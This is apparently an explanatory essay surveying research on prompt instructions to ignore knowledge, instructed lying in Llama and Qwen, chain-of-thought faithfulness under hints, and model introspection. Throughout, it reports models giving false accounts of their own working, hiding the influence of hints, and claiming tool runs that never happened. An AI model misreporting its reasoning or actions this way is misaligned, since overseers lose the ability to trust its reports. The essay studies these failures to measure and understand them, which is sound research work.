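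Step-by-step reasoning helped when the question was only about dates. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B had to answer whether 900 historical events had occurred, with cutoffs set between zero and nine years before each event. It correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the cutoff instruction alone and 82.2% when it also reasoned step by step. The best prompt, which made it restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years, reached 89.5%. However, the right answer was "no" at every cutoff, so a model that had become more likely to answer "no" to any question would also have improved.

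### Forecasting events that have already happened

Researchers would like to test models' forecasting on past events, because waiting for future ones can take years. But the models may have read how those events turned out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether a cutoff instruction solves this problem. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 were settled before any of the models' training data ended, so every model had probably read the outcome. The other 276 were settled after all the training data ended.

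The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Each forecast received a Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both groups of questions.

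Without the instruction, the models did much better on events they could have read about. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events such as elections more deeply, so the instruction has less effect on them.

The gap has two other possible explanations. The later questions may have been harder. They were also further from January 2023, so even a perfectly obedient model should have done worse on them. Comparing two models on the same questions addresses both objections. Questions settled in the last three months of 2024 fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after GPT-5.1's, and DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. Better general forecasting ability doesn't explain this, since DeepSeek did slightly worse on events that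 neither model could have read about, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. DeepSeek may have used news from late 2024 rather than the outcomes themselves, but that would also have violated the prompt.

Early predictions by human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the first group of questions and 0.243 on the second, so people found the two groups about equally hard.

### Reasoning that looks clean

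Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason before forecasting, then searched the reasoning for information that a person could not have known in January 2023. About 98% of the reasoning contained no such information, yet the gap in accuracy hardly changed.

Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. Most leaks were impossible to spot in a single answer and became visible only in the scores for many questions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, and cited the rarity of such ceasefires within a year. A careful person could have reached that figure without knowing the outcome, so the explanation doesn't reveal whether the model used it.

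The three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models had cleaner traces than the other six but a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067. The researchers believe that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so the models learn to construct an acceptable argument for an answer they already know. The researchers didn't test this, and the models may also remember more outcomes. The comparison is also less clear because the other six include two GPT-OSS models, which write reasoning traces too.

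Reasoning models do better on questions like the Tokyo Olympics one because these have a definite answer under the cutoff, which a model can reach by reasoning. But almost any probability is defensible in a forecast, so reasoning doesn't have to lead the model away from the outcome it learned in training.

*Fake Date Tests* (2026) found a similar mismatch in economic forecasts. It asked models for the same forecast with the real date and with a fake one, and told them not to use later information. In a sample of responses for November 2008 and May 2021, the explanations almost never referred to later events. Even so, all the models forecast higher economic growth with the real date than with the fake one.

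Asking a model what it remembers isn't a reliable test of what it knows either. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) warns that a failure to recall something shows only that one particular question didn't bring it out. It is safer to train a model only on text written before the cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with a separate model for each cutoff year, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. Text written after a model's cutoff becomes steadily harder for it to predict, as expected if it had seen none of it. Training such models costs far more than adding a sentence to a prompt, and models of that size are much weaker than the ones people want to test.

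### A useless sentence in an arithmetic problem

A model can fail to ignore information even when it doesn't help with the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K and added one irrelevant sentence to each, in many variations. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48, but after the researchers added a sentence about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months, an OpenAI model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96.

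They then put this sentence at the start of the prompt: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The table gives the results for code-davinci-002, the main model they tested, with four ways of prompting it to write out a solution.

| Way of solving | Original problem | Irrelevant sentence added | Also told it may ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, after one solved example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
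| Smaller questions solved in turn | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| A short computer program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% |

The instruction helped every time, but it recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Its meaning seems to matter, because the words "Solve grade school math problems" made no significant difference by themselves. The instruction did not raise accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems, so it did not make the model more careful in general.

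Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they were on the same topic as the problem and so might have seemed relevant. With the first method in the table, accuracy was 63.1% with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% with a sentence about something else, such as a person's shoe size.

### Do newer models still fall for it?

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the irrelevant part harder to spot by adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Solved examples with similar irrelevant clauses did little to help. The researchers took this as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

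But a clause can seem relevant because it arguably is relevant. If a problem says that a few of the apricots on a tree are unusually small, a reader may well assume the writer wants to exclude them, because people don't usually mention such details for no reason.

An informal rerun published online in 2026 tested this objection with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were never released, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. With all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. The testers then had GPT-5.5 remove every clause that a reasonable person might take into account, leaving 117. On these, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

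This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original effect, even for GPT-4o, which was in both studies. It doesn't show that the models can disregard every irrelevant clause, because a filter that relies on a language model may keep the clauses that such models easily recognise as irrelevant. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were still close to zero.

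Other retests had similar results. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added increasing amounts of irrelevant context to the 100 problems on which *GSM-Symbolic* is based. Of the models it tested, only GPT-4o mini collapsed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a different claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, that changing the names and numbers in a problem lowers accuracy, and found a significant effect in only 40% of models.

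The prompts in these retests didn't tell the models to ignore anything, but the results suggest why the sentence used in 2023 worked. "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information" tells the model that the problem may contain some, so it need not treat every number as relevant. The instruction helps the model interpret the problem, which is easier than suppressing a fact that would improve its answer.

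### "Imagine that I had removed this person's race"

An applicant's race or gender is a harder case, because the model may favour certain groups whether or not this helps it to answer. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, studied this in Claude 2.0. They wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer, and changed only the person's age, race and gender. This gave 9,450 questions. They compared the model's probability p of answering "yes" with its probability for a white man of 60:

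score = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability for the 60-year-old white man. A score of 0 means no difference. If p₀ is 50%, a score of 1 means the other person's probability is 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured older people. The researchers then added various sentences to the prompt. One of the most effective additions was a warning that discrimination was illegal. In another, the user explained that a technical quirk had forced them to include the full profile, said that using protected characteristics was illegal, and asked the model to imagine the profile without them. With either addition, the average score across seven characteristics was about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%.

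The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model was still distinguishing between applicants on other grounds. The correlation matters because a model could also score 0 by giving everyone the same answer.

Tamkin and colleagues warned that their descriptions were only a paragraph long, whereas real users might supply whole CVs or medical records. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether the result would hold in more realistic conditions.

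With simple hiring prompts like those in earlier studies, instructions against bias again reduced it to almost nothing. Bias returned when the prompts kept those instructions but also included a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the difference between the interview rates of Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, details about Meta produced differences of 6 to 9 points. The bias always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

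Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial bias in the Meta example. The bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where changing only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

### Why did the same kind of instruction stop working?

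The two studies used different models and measures, so their numbers aren't comparable. But these differences can't explain why the instructions failed, because Karvonen and Marks saw them succeed and fail in the same models when only the surrounding detail changed.

Karvonen and Marks suspected the phrases on Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the bias was about the same after they removed those phrases. The added detail may also have made more decisions close. A slight preference can decide a borderline case, though it changes nothing for a candidate the model would accept anyway, and a rule to accept only the top 10% might create more borderline cases. They didn't test this explanation, and conclude only that the parts of a prompt interact in ways that users can't predict.

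They also tried changing the activations, which was possible only in the four open models. For race, they averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, and used the difference to define a direction u of length one. At every token and layer, they then replaced the activation vector v with:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The number b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. The change gives every candidate the same neutral value along u and leaves everything at right angles to u as it was. The researchers did the same for gender.

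The edit reduced bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the CV gave no name and implied race only through membership of a college alumni group, such as Morehouse College's, where most students are Black. The directions came from short, artificial prompts of the kind used in 2023, so they generalized well beyond those prompts. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point in two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others.

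The researchers left the instructions in the prompts when they made the edit. If removing the race direction removed the bias, the models must have been representing race and using it in their decisions despite being instructed not to. Similarly, in the experiments with "ignore" instructions on the J-space, a concept became less active but did not disappear.

This kind of edit works only if researchers know in advance which attribute to remove and have access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women.

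### Giving the wrong answer on purpose

A model told to answer wrongly has to use what it knows. If it ignored its knowledge, it would get about half of a set of true-or-false questions right. To get nearly all of them wrong, it has to work out the right answers and reverse them.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, prompted LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie about easy statements on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. With an honest prompt, the model could reach an accuracy above 95%. With the best lying prompts, accuracy was often below 5%. To make the model lie consistently, the researchers had to start its reply with words such as "The statement is definitely". Smaller versions of the model lied much less reliably.

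To find where in the model the answer changed, the researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones under an honest prompt, then applied the same probes under a prompt to lie. In the early and middle layers, many probes worked under both prompts, with accuracy of up to 90%. After about layer 23, many became less accurate under the prompt to lie, in some cases falling to 10%. The later layers still distinguished true from false but represented the distinction in reverse, since a probe that is wrong 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time if its labels were swapped.

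Campbell and colleagues confirmed the location by copying the output of attention heads from an honest run into a lying run at the last 25 tokens. Doing this in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying only the 46 heads that mattered most, fewer than 1% of the heads in the network, raised it to 83% on the scientific facts they had used to choose those heads. On the other five subjects, the share was between 40% and 72%, still far above the rate without copying.

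### Where does the answer turn in newer models?

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Probes could predict whether the model would write "True" or "False" under all three. They were most accurate around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. The paper concludes that the factual information is still present in these layers and that later layers turn it into the false answer.

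The probes don't establish this by themselves. If a model reliably lies, its reply is the reverse of the truth, so a probe that can predict one can also predict the other. The probe would succeed whether the layer represented the true answer or had already switched to the false one. Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by training a probe under one instruction and testing it under the other.

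*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instead used causal interventions, disabling parts of the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B and measuring how much less it lied. The parts that affected lying were mostly in layers 13 to 23, later than in the Llama model the paper also tested. Blocking information from the words that asked for a lie also reduced lying when done at certain layers. Only a few of the 84 attention heads in three of the layers made a clear difference, much as in the 2023 experiment.

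The studies therefore agree that a model told to answer falsely still works with the right answer, and the two that used interventions traced much of the reversal to a small number of heads. The reversal happened about a quarter of the way through LLaMA-2-70b-chat but mostly in the second half of Qwen2.5-7B, though the studies differed in method as well as model. Reversing "true" and "false" is also the simplest kind of lie. A model that has to give a false account of an event must also invent the details, and the true-or-false experiments can't show whether the same layers would do that.

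## Do models' accounts of their working match what they did?

After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked it how it had reached 95. The model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15 and carry the 1 to the tens column. Its circuits had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a memorised last digit.

The false account is not very surprising. Training text contains many descriptions of carrying, so a model learns to write one when someone asks how it got a sum. It learns addition itself separately, because predicting the next token sometimes requires the right total. Ordinary training doesn't compare the description with the circuits that do the addition, so the two can differ without making the model worse at explaining or adding.

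A model that says "I did not calculate" may just be writing what usually follows such an instruction. Even with Haiku's circuits in view, it is unclear whether that statement would be true. The network combined two numbers and got the right total, which most people would call calculating, but a person who recalled the last digit from memory might say they simply knew it. "I worked it out" is no more reliable, because if the model wrote no steps, only its activations could confirm it, and any steps it did write may not be the ones that produced the answer.

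Claims about actions outside the network are easier to check. Transluce, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run computations that it could not have run. A developer can check a claim like this against the tools the model had and the record of how it used them, but no such record exists for arithmetic inside a forward pass.

### Slipping a hint into the question

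Researchers can test some explanations without looking at activations. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is probably the reason. They then check whether the model's explanation admits this:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

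Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

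These rates are low, but ordinary chat models do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Another experiment suggested that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which may explain part of the difference.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of these replications, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, or about 29%. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,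 and had little to do with a model's size.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in one study, 59% in another and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues. One hint attributed the suggested answer to a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject, and another told the model to use an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Such hints are harder to leave unmentioned. The online service that Young used may also have run an updated version of the model, and the judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

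The scoring method greatly affects the results, even for the same outputs. Young also scored these outputs with a second procedure. It searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and accepted any match. If there was no match, three other models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The Sonnet judge applied that stricter test in every case. The table omits the sixth hint, which reordered the options and changed few answers.

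| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

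When the professor's hint had changed the answer, nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the opinion, dismiss it and then give other reasons for choosing the same option. The keyword search counts such a trace as honest, though it is arguably the most misleading kind of explanation.

The judge found more acknowledgement of hints that involved cheating than of hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young describes, found an even sharper contrast when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A model has less reason to comment on a hint that agrees with its own solution, so the low figure is not necessarily a sign of concealment. But the contrast makes a single faithfulness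 rate of little use for predicting how a model will behave with other hints.

Young also compared the traces with the replies. Keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their replies. But the gap could have other causes. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room to explain the reasoning. A trace often restates the question and may pick up the keywords that way. Whatever the cause, users who see only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

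### Does an explanation have to mention the hint?

In hint experiments, an explanation counts as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A chain of thought is much shorter than the computation behind it, and it may describe one real part of the process while omitting another.

The paper supports this with a measure called faithful@k, which looks for a faithful explanation among several attempts at the same question. The score rose with more attempts, sharply for hints from a professor but hardly at all for data tags or black squares that marked an answer. The paper interprets the rise to mean that the hint shapes the reasoning in every run, but the model only sometimes has room to mention it.

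A measure that picks the best of several attempts tends to rise with more attempts anyway, so the rise alone is weak evidence. The difference between hints is more useful because it suggests that a model can sometimes describe the professor's influence, but almost never the influence of the black squares. The paper's automatic judge was also poor at detecting mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though the paper reports that its findings did not change.

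This objection protects explanations that leave something out. It doesn't help Haiku's account of addition, which describes a step that did not take place.

### Telling the model to disclose what influenced it

If models leave out hints because nobody asked about them, an instruction might fix this. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) uses a "source-attribution directive", which tells the model to state what shaped its answer. It contrasts this with work by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, whose system prompts tell the model to focus on the task and set background details aside.

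A model told to report which hints influenced its answer could mention every hint in the prompt, including those that had no effect. Its acknowledgement rate would rise to 100%, but readers would know no more about why it chose its answer. A good test therefore has to include hints that didn't change the answer and check that the model doesn't claim they did.

A general request for honesty can help in some settings. In 2025, Anthropic found that prompts encouraging honesty were among the best remedies in tests where models made statements they believed to be false, along with fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. But the models in those tests had the right information and stated something else. Honesty prompts can't be expected to help Haiku as much, because a model can report how it added two numbers only if that information reaches the part of the network that writes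 the explanation.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which one item almost always appeared. They then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning trace telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model replied, they asked it directly, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

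| Model | Item listed, no planted text | Item listed, extreme reason | Planted reason disclosed | Item listed, plausible reason | Planted reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly changed the lists, but the models usually gave another reason for the omission, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. When the planted reason was plausible, Qwen3-235B disclosed it in most cases, so a direct question can reveal the real reason. It disclosed the extreme reason only 17.9% of the time.

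If the follow-up was set up the same way for both kinds of reason, inability to see the trace can't explain this contrast. One response that disclosed its reason referred to an instruction in its "private 'think' section". A model that reads "I hate humans" in its trace may also not see the sentence as its own. Giving another explanation would then be inaccurate but not exactly a cover-up.

Hao and colleagues counted a response as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so they describe their rates as lower bounds. They may also have understated DeepSeek-R1's rates by asking why it left out Einstein even when its list included him. They report asking a follow-up question for all 30,000 samples with planted text, which would include such lists. If those cases are in the total and none counted as disclosure, the rate among real omissions would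 be about 63% for plausible reasons, but still only about 7% for extreme ones.

The researchers also found that Qwen3-8B's activations during its invented explanations partly matched directions for sycophancy and, less strongly, dishonesty. The highest correlation was 0.56. A polite explanation might match the sycophancy direction whether or not it was true, so this finding adds little to the behavioural result.

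Changes to training may do more than a request in the prompt to make models' accounts match what they did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems that came with hints. Under ordinary training with rewards, the models increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training method each made the models mention hints substantially more often. The researchers also altered the hint, either in the prompt or in the chain of thought, to see which one the answer depended on. The new methods had made the answer depend more on the written steps, so the models had learned more than a habit of mentioning hints.

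### Changing the self-description without changing the behaviour

An instruction can easily change what a model says about itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 chat models with standard personality questionnaires and then with tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model resolved a moral dilemma, then saw it again with an opposing opinion from the user. The researchers measured how often the model changed its answer to agree.

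A prompt that gave the model an agreeable persona had a large effect on its self-reported agreeableness (coefficient 3.95, p < 0.001) but almost no effect on how often the model gave in to the user (0.03, p = 0.67). Even without personas, self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

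Whether a model's self-reported agreeableness matches its behaviour depends on what agreeableness should mean for a model. An agreeable person might be warm to a friend and still not change their mind about a moral dilemma, so a task that tests whether the model changes its mind may miss other behaviour that the persona did change. Personas can also affect how accurately a model answers, among other things. But if a user writes "you are careful and never guess" and then asks the model whether it is careful, the answer will mostly reflect that instruction.

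### What would count as introspection?

For a self-report to be informative, it has to be more than plausible text. Lindsey proposes four criteria for saying that a model shows introspective awareness of some state inside it:

- The report is accurate.
- The report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey calls this grounding.
- The influence runs inside the network. If the model could have inferred the state by reading its own output, the report doesn't count.
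- The network registers the state as a state before it reports it, and doesn't merely turn it into words.

Haiku's account of addition fails the first criterion. A model that correctly says it is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes the first but probably fails the second, because it learned the sentence in training. The last criterion is the hardest to apply. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that word has become likely. The report would be true, but the model would not have detected anything about its own state before writing it.

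Other definitions of introspection are less strict or use different criteria. Comșa and Shanahan require an accurate report of an internal state and a causal process that links the two. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data alone. Kammerer and Frankish require that a system represent its current mental states in a way that helps it control its behaviour.

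Song and colleagues object that a definition like Comșa and Shanahan's is too broad. A model could read its own earlier replies, notice that they are unusual and correctly conclude something about its state. The report would be accurate and have the right kind of cause, but anyone else could have drawn the same conclusion from the same replies. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to reveal internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could carry out with the same amount of computation or less.

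By this standard, a high acknowledgement rate in the hint experiments isn't evidence of introspection. A reader who sees the professor's opinion in the prompt and the same answer from the model can guess that the opinion influenced the answer. A model that acknowledges the hint may be making the same inference. A high rate is still useful to anyone who monitors the model.

### Detecting an injected concept

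Lindsey put concepts directly into a model's activations to give it something that an outside reader could not know. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey added a concept vector at one layer, from just before the question through the reply. The experiment used vectors for 50 random words, extracted in the same way as the "aquariums" vector in the experiments on silent thinking.

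At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. They had to report noticing it before they wrote the word, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. The standard Claude models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Their true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, which is far too low to explain the 20% success rate.

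Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first is that the added vector makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. But the model did not say "yes" more often when the same vectors were present during unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The second is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to have the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

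A model can also detect something without being able to identify it. Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which stand for no known concept, though only at a higher strength. The words it gave for them had no apparent pattern. Even in successful trials, Lindsey treats only the model's detection and naming of the concept as established. When the model adds that a thought feels "overly intense", it may be making that up, much as Haiku made up the carried 1.

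Explaining what to look for seems to help a model report on its activations. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested real awareness of the concept. Training also matters, since models with only pre-training often reported injections that hadn't happened and showed no net ability to detect real ones. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also had high false-alarm rates.

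### A true cause and a false report

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a self-report can depend on the model's internal state and still be wrong. The model had to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model normally answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

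Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the prefilled word. The model tended to accept the word as intentional and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector after the prefill had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared, as if it were checking what it had been about to say.

Someone who saw only the text would have done better than the model, because they would still find "bread" out of place and guess that the model had not chosen it. The model was wrong because it relied on its own activations, which the reader could not see and Lindsey had altered. In ordinary use nobody tampers with the activations, so the same check would usually help a model recognise words that someone else had put into its reply. The check worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the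 network, whereas detecting injected concepts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow abilities of this kind rather than one general ability to examine themselves.

### From soccer to rugby

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests reports about what a model has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They used the Jacobian lens, which reads activations as words the model may go on to write. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed the same word. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" lens vector with the "Rugby" one, the model said it had thought of rugby.

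They repeated this in 14 categories, including languages, countries and animals, always choosing a new item from outside the model's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials. The lens finds vectors by their tendency to make a model write particular words, which makes this result less impressive.

A fairer test used concept vectors extracted without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into the part inside the J-space, which the lens can describe and which accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the part outside it. They gave both parts the same strength and used each for swaps. The part inside the J-space brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. When they stopped the outside part from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its effect disappeared.

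The reports therefore depend on only a small part of the model's internal state, which is one reason an honest model could still give a false account of its working. In the line-length experiment, the network used a character count to decide where to break a line, although the lens showed no trace of the count. A model in that position might say that it had not counted, and its report could match everything available to it. If "I did not calculate" is wrong for a similar reason, telling the model to be honest won't correct it.

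Naming a sport also doesn't meet Lindsey's last criterion, because the model could be turning the most active concept into a word. In a variation on the injection experiment, Gurnee and colleagues started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let it name the thought. With nothing injected, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the prompt. When the researchers injected "lightning" during the prompt, the model named lightning instead. It wrote the word only when the reply called for it, so the injection hadn't simply made the word likely everywhere. But the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, so this experiment is similarly limited and tests only whether the model can name the concept.

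### Reporting what training has taught

Models may be able to describe their lasting habits better than their passing states. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose work Lindsey summarises, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options by weighing their attributes. When choosing a flat, for example, a model might learn to give light a large weight and price a very small one. The researchers drew the weights at random, so the models could not infer them from common sense. When asked, the models reported these weights accurately without first seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

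This is the best evidence so far that a model can describe something about how it makes decisions. But earlier work by Laine and colleagues shows that the ability is limited. They gave models situations in which two decision rules applied equally well, and asked each model which rule it would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that the models did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues question whether this shows that models have special access to their own workings. They argue that a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. After accounting for similarity, they found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself.

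That explanation works less well for the learned weights. GPT-4o before fine-tuning closely resembles GPT-4o after it, but had no access to the weights, which researchers drew at random. An outsider could estimate them only by watching many choices, which takes far more work than asking one question. The results therefore seem to meet Song and colleagues' standard, unless "special knowledge" includes the examples used in fine-tuning. Still, the model may be recalling a fact it learned about itself during training rather than examining its decisions as it makes them. Lindsey thinks that awareness of learned habits comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism, and cites work by Wang and colleagues. In that work, a model was still aware of a risk-seeking habit that it had learned only through a steering vector, a direction added to its activations.

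Whether a model has an advantage over an outsider in identifying an injected concept depends on what the outsider can see. Someone who has only the conversation can't know that "bread" is active in the network, so a model that names it in even 20% of trials has a clear advantage. This is partly why Lindsey finds Song and colleagues' definition more compelling than the alternatives. A researcher who can read the activations might do much better than the model by comparing them with a list of concept vectors, which takes very little computation. It is unclear whether Song and colleagues' phrase "without special knowledge" excludes that researcher.

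Researchers could apply the same standard to a model that says it did not calculate. They would collect many such statements and use activations to establish which were true. They would then show a second model only the prompt and the answer and ask it to guess whether the first model had calculated. If the first model was right no more often than the second, its statements would add no information beyond the prompt and the answer.
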